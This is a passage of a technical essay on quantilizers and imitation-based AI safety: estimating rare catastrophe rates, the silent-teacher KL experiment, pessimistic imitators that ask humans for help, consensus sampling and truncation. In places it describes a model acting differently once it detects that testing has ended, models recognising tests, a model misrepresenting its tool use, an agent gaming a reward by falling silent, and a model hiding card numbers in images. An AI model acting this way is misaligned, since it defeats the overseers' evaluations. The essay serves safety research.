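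If the run contains a single catastrophe, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, though the designers would probably retrain the model and restart the test. Measuring the rate takes many more trials than showing that it is low. To estimate a rate of one in 100 million with a standard error of 10% of that rate, a tester needs about ten billion trials. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which concerns how often models reproduce their training text, makes the same point that estimating a small probability by sampling takes orders of magnitude more samples than detecting it.

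Generating 300 million plans of 500 tokens each takes 150 billion tokens, which a large developer could afford. But people would need five million hours to read the plans at one minute each, so the tester needs an automatic judge.

Nobody can count catastrophes without defining them. Having to do so gives up one of the quantilizer's main attractions, which is that the theorem doesn't require the designers to write down what counts as harm. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, suggest defining an event by asking another model a fixed question about the output, such as whether a piece of code contains bugs. They add that a definition of deliberate catastrophe would have to be so strict that a model couldn't meet it by accident.

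If the judge misses nine catastrophes in ten, whatever their kind, the upper limit rises to 30/n. If it always misses a certain kind, the test gives no limit on that kind. For example, a judge that isn't shown the 400-euro invoice would classify the bookkeeper's email about transferring the full balance as harmless. False alarms are less serious because people can check the flagged plans. If the judge wrongly flags one plan in 10,000, they have 30,000 plans to check, which takes about 500 hours.

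The limit also applies only to the mix of situations in the test, and small changes in a situation can greatly change the probability of a harmful output. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that were not meant as tricks. When one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. When the request instead asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. These were safety-trained models facing hostile requests, so an imitator of careful people may be less sensitive to wording, but finding no harmful outputs with one wording is still little evidence about another.

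### Reaching rarer events with fewer samples

Importance sampling is the standard way to study events too rare to sample directly. The tester draws from a second distribution in which the event is common, then weights each draw by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the second distribution. If a harmful text has a probability of one in ten under the second distribution and one in 100,000 under the real model, each appearance counts as a ten-thousandth of a harmful text. With enough draws, the average of these weighted counts approaches the real model's probability of producing a harmful text, provided that the second distribution can produce every harmful text the real model can.

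Angell and colleagues get the second distribution by making the model unsafe. They compute the average difference between its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the activations while the model writes. Their estimates needed ten to twenty times fewer draws to match those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 draws were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The same reduction would turn 300 million trials into 15 to 30 million.

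The saving probably doesn't carry over so simply. The method also produced estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², but 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check an estimate that small. The real model may fail in a way that its unsafe version rarely does, in which case the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of a problem. Drawing n samples from the unsafe version without a failure therefore doesn't give an upper limit like 3/n on the real model's failure rate. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only single responses.

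*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to the questions a model receives. Failures cluster in certain kinds of question, so its method learns which kinds those are and samples them more often. The estimates had relative standard errors of about 1% for models that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 questions. Those failure rates are at least ten thousand times the target of one in 100 million.

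For probabilities below one in a million, the evidence comes from very small models. Wu and Hilton fed random strings, such as hexadecimal digits or fragments of Python code, to transformers with one, two and four layers. They tested methods for estimating how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for most of these tokens to come up even once in ordinary sampling.

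Importance sampling over inputs did best. A second approach also did better than ordinary sampling. It recorded the model's activations just before the output layer, split each one into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part as if the two were independent, which turned 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating outputs as random. The practical worry is a model that behaves well until its input contains some sign that testing is over. A search for inputs that make it misbehave might never find that sign.

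Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches on the same small models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had repaired such zeros by fitting a correction to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real test. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

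Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A probability of one in 100 million, for example, is eight steps of one in ten. At each step, the program keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token and makes altered copies of them for the next step. It then multiplies together the fractions kept at each step. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike, this was the most accurate method on two of the three models and about level on the third. When underestimates are much worse than overestimates, the older method could be the better choice because it tends to overestimate. This is the case for a quantilizer's designers, since an underestimate could make them believe they have a guarantee that they don't.

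*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same stepwise idea to much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. The researchers could estimate the probability of extremely long answers from as few as 200 responses. But the prompts were strings of tokens picked by a random-number procedure, and the researchers warn that the results don't measure how often users would see such answers.

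The stepwise approach also needs a scale from harmless to catastrophic, so that the program can measure how close an output is to catastrophe. For long answers, the scale can be length. For the bookkeeper, it might be the share of the balance that leaves the account. But there is no obvious intermediate step between a harmless payment and one that sends the right amount to a fraudster's account. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses related methods from statistical physics. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments mainly concern the readability of text from a small model trained on simple stories. Readability is also easy to put on a scale.

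The most ambitious proposal is to estimate tail probabilities without sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. They start with a statistical summary of all possible inputs (averages, correlations and some higher-order terms) and calculate how each layer changes it. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples would take, they estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%. With the same compute, ordinary sampling does worse than a guess of zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,700.

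This method doesn't need an example of the catastrophe, so a hidden trigger wouldn't defeat it in the same way. Developers might also be able to use it to train a model directly for lower estimated risk. But so far it has good guarantees only for untrained networks with random weights, and for inputs with a simple mathematical description. Neither condition holds for an imitator of people, which is a trained network whose inputs are human situations that nobody can describe with a formula. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem and suspect that solving it will require a record of how training shaped the weights.

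### Forecasting from smaller tests

Another approach is to measure moderately rare events and extrapolate. Jones and colleagues do this across queries, converting each query's elicitation probability p (its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour) into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that among the riskiest queries this score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

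Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.0001% for the riskiest query in 100 and 0.01% for the riskiest in 1,000. The line then predicts about 0.2% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A small test can therefore reveal the risk of a serious problem later, even if nothing went wrong during the test.

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

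Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the later queries came from the same source as the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't afford to run that many. The forecasts also depend on the line staying straight. If a catastrophe depends on a trigger unrelated to the ordinary failures in the test, the ten riskiest ordinary queries contain no information about it.

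Developers have begun to make such forecasts before releasing a model and to check them afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a new one. A GPT-5 model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews.

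The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In the categories to which both methods apply, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when a rate changed by at least half, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests with deliberately difficult prompts. The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

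Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 when predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the live product, and suspect that the main one was in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected. An error of that size is tolerable for a nuisance, but if a quantilizer's designers underestimated the catastrophe rate by the same factor, the real bound would be 21 times weaker than the published one.

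Tests that a model can recognize are poor evidence of what it does elsewhere, which gives real conversations one clear advantage over invented tests. When a GPT-5.2 model had to classify records as tests or ordinary use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of ordinary conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change things outside the conversation. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, with a copy of the relevant code to run commands in. A GPT-5.4 model could then no longer tell real records of coding work from simulated ones better than chance. Catastrophes may still depend on details of the outside world that such a simulation gets wrong.

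Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it appears at least once is about 10%. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. They add that even this wouldn't be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that the old conversations don't bring out.

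## Can an optimizer exploit what the imitator has not ruled out?

In theory, an optimizer can exploit what the imitator has not ruled out. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator assigns some probability to acts that the people it imitates would never commit, and an agent that searches for high reward can choose only such acts. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized imitator and find a milder version of it in a real language model. They studied reinforcement learning with a KL limit, a common way to tune chatbots, in which the agent pursues reward while keeping its KL divergence from a pretrained model small. A quantilizer is less vulnerable to this problem than these agents, provided it selects mildly and doesn't select often.

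### Why the leftover probability is there

Suppose an imitator has learned from years of a bookkeeper's records, and the firm then changes its bank for the first time. The records fit the hypothesis that the bookkeeper always pays invoices correctly. They also fit the hypothesis that the bookkeeper pays them correctly until the firm changes its bank, then transfers the whole balance to a private account. Both hypotheses make identical predictions until the change, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. The imitator can prefer the first because it is simpler, but it must still give the second some probability.

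Simple acts keep more of this probability than complicated ones. An imitator that favours simple hypotheses gives far more weight to "transfer everything" than to a particular series of forty odd payments, which takes many more words to describe. Cohen and colleagues argue that behaviour with nearly the highest possible reward is also simple, because a short program can specify it by searching for the actions with the highest reward and taking them.

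An agent that gets the reward can then raise the probability of that behaviour from tiny to near certain. If the imitator gives an act probability p, a policy that always takes that act has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the imitator. This is 4.6 nats for a one-in-100 act and only 20.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion act.

### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. With ordinary distance, if Anna lives within a mile of Ben and Ben within a mile of Carla, Anna lives within two miles of Carla. Cohen and colleagues show that this rule fails for KL divergence with an example that has only two outcomes. In the earlier example, the imitator commits a catastrophic act 1% of the time and people never do. If an agent behaves exactly like that imitator, KL(agent‖imitator) is zero but KL(agent‖human) is infinite.

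Training keeps the divergence from human to imitator small, and the KL limit does the same for the divergence from agent to imitator, but neither bounds the divergence from agent to human.

An infinite divergence may matter little in practice, since few human rates are exactly zero. The paper's main theorem is more worrying, and concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian learning that no computer can carry out exactly. The learner starts with every program that might be producing the human's actions and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. Its forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

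The proof modifies any one of these programs so that it behaves identically until some event E happens, such as the change of bank, and from then on searches for actions with a high expected reward. Describing the event, the reward function, the level of reward to aim for and the search adds Δ bits, so the modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. If E has never happened before, both versions have made the same predictions, so the data can't have changed the ratio of their weights. Because this holds for every program in the mixture, when E first happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that now search for high-reward actions.

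The imitator thus gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. An agent can therefore switch to that policy for the rest of its run and add at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, of KL divergence from the imitator. Copying the imitator while it waits for E adds none. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent runs or how safe the humans were.

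More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses dates as events, since "step one trillion" has a short description and is still new after billions of steps. Some of those dates may be too distant to matter in practice, but the paper also gives the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

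The theorem's practical importance depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues call its fixed part small, just enough code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But at eight bits per character, a program of 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, so the optimizer could need a budget of up to 693 nats. Their experiment used budgets of 10 and 20. The theorem shows that no amount of data makes a large enough budget safe, but it doesn't by itself show that budgets like those in the experiment are unsafe for a real model.

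Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can be worse, because the agent could move a fixed amount of probability onto whatever earned the most reward, however unlikely it was before. A limit of 0.01 would let it raise a one-in-a-billion act to 1%, even with a perfect imitator. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any act that the base distribution gives zero probability.

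### The silent teacher

In the experiment, an agent plays a teacher who chats with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without chatbot tuning, writes the student's lines and also serves as the imitator that the agent must stay close to. A separate model scores how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as its reward. A conversation ends after 256 tokens.

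The agent had a KL budget for the whole conversation and could choose when to use it. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student is too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty turns are also short, so more of them fit into the conversation, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more still. A budget of 10 nats was too small for all of these changes, but the agent still used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

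Almost all of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start. After a few empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so the agent can continue with little further divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total divergence, the share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The divergence per token fell, but the behaviour became no more human. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor total divergence instead of divergence per token.

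They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chatbot model, compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. plain Mixtral | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. plain Mixtral | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

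More optimization made the teacher worse and simpler. Cohen and colleagues use a rough calculation to judge whether the agent was exploiting a mistake in Mixtral or a habit that real people have. An agent that always does something people do less than once in 22,026 conversations is more than 10 nats from those people, because e¹⁰ is about 22,026. They find it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral was trained on.

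This is a guess, since nobody counted the empty turns in the data. Web text also contains blank forms and broken transcripts, which could make empty turns more common there than in real classrooms. The 10-nat agents were silent only some of the time, so the behaviour would have to be even rarer among people for the calculation to work.

The experiment supports most of the argument. The imitator had not ruled out a simple, unhuman pattern, and the agent found and amplified it. But the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple *because* it maximizes reward. Silence is a simple pattern whatever the reward is, and it happened to score well under this one.

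### From a KL budget to a quantilizer

A q-quantilizer never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/q. Its KL divergence from its base distribution is the average of the logarithms of those multiples, so it can't exceed ln(1/q). With q = 0.01, the divergence is at most 4.6 nats. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 0.00005, which is roughly like picking the best of 22,000 plans, and a limit of 20 nats to picking the best of 485 million.

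The conversion works in only one direction, because a KL-limited agent can use its entire KL budget to make a single act more likely. The table shows how likely each kind of agent could make a disaster to which the imitator gives a probability of one in a billion.

| q | KL budget (nats) | Quantilizer, at most | KL-limited agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 in 100 million | 13% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 in 10 million | 25% |
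| 0.000045 | 10 | 1 in 45,000 | 52% |
| 0.000000002 | 20 | 49% | 97% |

With mild selection, the quantilizer is millions of times safer in the worst case. With very strong selection, the difference nearly disappears. (The agents in the experiment fall somewhere in between. After every token, the program subtracted the logarithm of that token's density ratio from the budget, which works roughly like a cap on the ratio for the whole conversation, although one unlikely token could overshoot it.)

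In the silent teacher example, if the 20-nat agents were silent in nearly every conversation, Mixtral must give such conversations a total probability of at least about one in 485 million. The 10-nat agents couldn't do this, which suggests that the probability is below one in 22,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then be silent at most once in 220 conversations, and perhaps as rarely as once in five million. But if silence earns the most reward and q is smaller than Mixtral's total probability for it, the quantilizer will always be silent.

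Repeated selection also reduces the safety margin. Each choice with q = 0.01 can reduce it by 4.6 nats, so five in a row can reduce it by 23 nats, which is more than the silent teacher's margin for a whole conversation.

Mild selection also doesn't help if the imitator's rate of disaster jumps in a new situation. Testers might establish a rate of one in a billion on ordinary days. If it rises to one in 10,000 on the day the firm changes its bank, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have a 1% chance of emptying the account. The quantilizer bound would still hold, but it would depend on the new rate, which nobody had measured.

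### How far does the result carry?

Nobody has run this experiment with a quantilizer. Also, a neural network doesn't keep a weighted list of every hypothesis that fits its data, as Solomonoff induction does. A real network might give the dishonest bookkeeper much more or much less probability than the theorem requires of the ideal learner. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their agent were too weak to show the full failure. The agent chose tokens with a single trained layer on top of Mixtral's activations. They defend Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and think a problem that arises there should worry people who build increasingly careful learners.

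The argument is about optimizing against an imitator, and some of the same researchers are fairly unworried about imitation alone. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each is flawed.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from past "normal behaviour" too. A third thought that rewards can be extrapolated further than behaviour, because a person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it took steps that the person would never have thought of. This limitation applies to any scheme tied to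 human conduct, including quantilizers, but it concerns usefulness rather than safety. Cohen and colleagues accept it and say that their approach leads to decent superhuman performance at best.

Another commenter compared the silent teacher to the tiny changes in an image that fool a classifier, and suggested checking outputs at several scales. A conversation might look normal token by token but strange when summarized. The commenter noted that a KL limit relative to the true human distribution would cover every scale automatically, but no one has that distribution.

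### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposes to fix this by replacing the imitator's average over hypotheses with a minimum. The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the human by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the missing probability is the chance that the imitator asks the human to choose instead.

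Suppose three hypotheses about the bookkeeper remain after the change of bank. A and B are two versions of honesty, and C is theft.

| | Weight | Pay in full | Ask for a discount | Empty the account | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 96% | 4% | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.399 | 90% | 10% | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | – |
| Ordinary average | – | 93.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% | – |
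| Minimum, α = 0.01 | – | 90% | 4% | 0 | 6% |
| Minimum, α = 0.0001 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With α = 0.01, the imitator ignores C and asks in 6% of cases. With α = 0.0001, it considers C and always asks. In both cases it never empties the account on its own. The ordinary average leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of emptying the account, which an optimizer can exploit.

The guarantee requires the true description of the human to be among the hypotheses. If its starting weight is w, it stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it stays, the minimum probability for any action cannot exceed the human's true probability of taking it. Any agent within b nats of this imitator is then also within b nats of the human, as Cohen and colleagues note. The same inequality restores the quantilizer bound, so an agent that quantilizes these lowered probabilities will choose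 an action at most 1/q times as often as the human would.

This works only if the program does not redistribute the missing probability among the remaining actions. In the α = 0.01 row, rescaling the two remaining actions to add up to 100% would raise the discount to 4.3%, which is above its true rate if A is correct. Rescaling can raise probabilities by a much larger factor when the hypotheses disagree more.

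An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless, so the rate of asking matters. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite. It is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The probability of asking must therefore die away, although the number of questions can grow forever. If it fell as one over the square root of the step number, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

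They tried the method on an invented travel agency, where the imitator learns to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients. It had about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the clients' requests. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes, and none did. With equal starting weights, the formula limits the number of times the imitator asks to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is far too high to help predict how often a practical version would ask.

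Another theorem limits the chance of any event that would be rare if the human acted the whole time, even when the imitator's actions change what happens next. But this limit is weak for the probabilities in question here, since lowering the event's probability under the human from one in a billion to one in 10⁹⁰ tightens it by at most a factor of about a thousand.

### Why there is no practical version

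A programmer can list half a million hypotheses about restaurant tastes, but not all the plausible hypotheses about how people write or act. The right α depends on the truth's starting weight, w, which nobody knows. α must be below w, and the limit on asking then grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w multiplies the limit by at least 16. No computer model is likely to describe a person exactly.

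Long outputs are a further problem. If an imitator that writes text asked for help on 5% of tokens, it would interrupt a 500-token plan about 25 times, and its chance of finishing the plan without help would be less than one in 100 billion.

One shortcut is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an output. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. Models with the same design and similar data may share errors. If they all assign a probability of one in a million to a disastrous output that people would produce with probability one in a billion, the minimum is still a thousand times too high.

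The closest practical attempt is PEPO, from Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They split a set of preferred and rejected responses into parts, tune a copy of a language model on each part, and favour responses to which every copy gives a high probability. Two or three copies were enough. With ordinary tuning, the model's win rate against its starting version rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped. With PEPO, it levelled off in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and PEPO also worked well at 34 billion.

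But PEPO learns from preferences instead of imitating people. It also rescales the minimums to add up to one, so the inequality that made the pessimistic imitator safe no longer holds. Its theorem covers the quality of responses in a simplified setting with a finite table of prompts and responses. Barla and colleagues suggest that a later version could answer "I do not know" when its copies disagree too much.

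The method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) can decline to answer. It uses several models, at least s of which should be safe, but the safe ones need not be identified. It draws a response from a random model and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that response, divided by the average over all the models. After R rejections, it gives up. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined.

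In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three models hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned such a picture, and the share of prompts it declined fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. Long text is much harder, because even harmless models may give very different probabilities to the same long response, and the method would then nearly always decline. The method can filter out unsafe responses to which only one model gives a high probability, but an error shared by all the models would remain.

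Pessimism can also go into other parts of an agent, such as the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained the reward model to underestimate reward, and agents then did better without a KL limit than with one. This approach relies on the reward model instead of the KL limit, so the reward model has to be pessimistic about every trick the agent might find.

Other methods let the agent ask a human for help but don't have it imitate the human. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent can learn to do well where some mistakes are permanent, while asking a mentor for help less and less often. The agent has to apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

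Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that treats novelty as a warning. The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for huge losses. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from an untried scheme and a great deal to lose. When the value it expects drops below a threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also does so at random, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time, and that its own optimizing never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The change of bank that the optimizer exploited would give this agent a reason to call the bookkeeper. But the agent is a mathematical ideal, because it relies on a variant of Solomonoff induction, and its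 safety guarantee doesn't cover anything a mentor has already done once.

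## Does trimming the tail restore the quantilizer's guarantee?

Trimming the tail removes some disastrous outputs from a quantilizer's base distribution, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Truncation rules rank tokens by probability, regardless of the harm they lead to, so a disastrous output made of ordinary tokens stays in the distribution and usually becomes more likely.

### What trimming removes

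Truncation gives some actions zero probability in the base distribution, and a quantilizer can't choose those actions however strongly it selects. Truncation also removes low-probability outputs, where imitators are least reliable. Li and colleagues mention a finding that low-probability tokens tend to go with uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and LeBrun and colleagues' small models gave too much probability to garbled text.

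In Hewitt and colleagues' mixture, with 1% noise at each step, a stray zero that turns a payment of 400 euros into 4,000 has a probability of about one in ten million. If a plan has 100 places where one such token would be disastrous, the total probability of disaster is about one in 100,000, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to one in 1,000. A cutoff of 0.0003 would reduce it to zero. The cutoff would also remove stray tokens from the other plans. Without it, more than 99% of 500-token plans would contain at least one.

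Designers can use the truncated sampler as the base distribution, but they still have to measure how often it produces a catastrophe. That measurement applies only to the cutoff and temperature they tested.

The proofs about truncation show only that a kept token's true probability is above zero, so they can't replace this measurement. A quantilizer's designers need to know how far the imitator's probability exceeds the human one, and Finlayson and colleagues note that a model can overestimate a log-probability by any amount. If people use a token once in a billion times and the model gives it 10%, its true probability is above zero, but the density ratio is 100 million.

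### Likelihood is not harm

A disastrous plan might require one token with a probability of 0.00001, while its other tokens are certain. Min-p with b = 0.1 cuts this token whenever the most likely token at that step has a probability above 0.0001, which is nearly always.

Now imagine a disaster that takes 20 tokens, none of them unusual. At each step, the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the token that leads towards the disaster has 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. (A bookkeeper might accept new bank details without checking them, then skip the second signature, and so on. Each lapse is common, but hardly anyone commits all of them in a row.) Min-p's cutoff is 0.06, so it keeps only the two main tokens and divides their probabilities by 0.9, which raises the 0.3 to 0.333 at every step.

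| Disaster | Before truncation | After min-p, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One stray token | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| Twenty ordinary tokens | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If these were the only two disasters, truncation would greatly reduce the total risk, because it removes one that was nearly 300,000 times more likely than the other, whose probability it raises eightfold. More generally, let f be the share of the catastrophe probability that lies on plans made only of kept tokens, and let g be the average factor by which truncation raises the probability of those plans. Truncation then multiplies the catastrophe rate by f × g. In this example f is about 3.5 in a million, but if it were one half, any g above 2 would make the agent more dangerous. Nobody has measured f for the kinds of catastrophe that matter.

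A stricter cutoff doesn't solve the problem. A rule strict enough to cut a token whose probability is 0.3 leaves only the most likely token at each of these steps. This is greedy decoding, so the quantilizer has no alternatives to choose from.

The eightfold rise comes from discarding garbled plans. Without truncation, 88% of the 20-token plans contain at least one of the thinly spread tokens, and truncation moves their probability to the other 12%. A sensible utility function would rank most garbled plans near the bottom. If it ranks all of them last, truncating and then taking the best 1% gives the same agent as taking the best 0.12% without truncation. Designers could cancel the eightfold rise by taking the best 8% of the truncated distribution instead. They would then need about 12 samples instead of 100, so truncation saves computation here even though it adds no protection against the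 20-token disaster.

### How much can a surviving plan gain?

Because of the rescaling by the retained mass Z at each step, a surviving plan of T tokens has the probability

truncated probability = original probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

If the rule always retains at least p, the plan gains at most a factor of p⁻ᵀ:

| Plan length | p = 0.99 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.2 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
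| 100 tokens | 2.7 | 169 | 38,000 |
| 500 tokens | 152 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 7.6 × 10²² |

A quantilizer multiplies this by up to 1/q. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, 100-token plans and q = 0.01, the worst-case factor relative to the untruncated imitator is about 17,000 instead of 100.

Nucleus sampling at least fixes p in advance. Top-k can retain as little probability mass as k divided by the vocabulary size, which is 0.1% for k = 50 and 50,000 tokens. With the same vocabulary and b = 0.1, min-p can in theory retain as little as 0.02%, if every token except the most likely one falls just short of the cutoff.

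Typical gains are much smaller than these limits. Nucleus sampling often retains more than p of the probability, because the most likely token alone may have 99.5%. If 80 steps of a 100-token plan retain 99.5% each and the other 20 retain 95.5% each, the plan's probability rises by a factor of 3.75, not 169. Because the truncated probabilities must still add up to one, plans that gain a factor of 169 can have at most 0.6% of the original probability between them. This doesn't rule out such gains for catastrophes, whose original probability is far lower than that.

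The gains are also uneven, and are largest for plans that pass through steps where the model is unsure and the rule cuts a lot. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, show that truncation can even reverse which of two texts is more likely. Suppose an instruction starts with "Pay" (55%) or "Move" (45%). After "Pay", the next word is "today" or "tomorrow", with 50% each. After "Move", it is "everything" with 40%, "half" with 20%, or one of thousands of other words that share the remaining 40%. Min-p with b = 0.1 cuts only those thousands of words. This raises "Move everything" from 18% to 30%, while "Pay today" stays at 27.5%.

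| Instruction | Untruncated | Rescaled at each step | Rescaled once, over whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay today" | 27.5% | 27.5% | 33.5% |
| "Move everything" | 18% | 30% | 22% |

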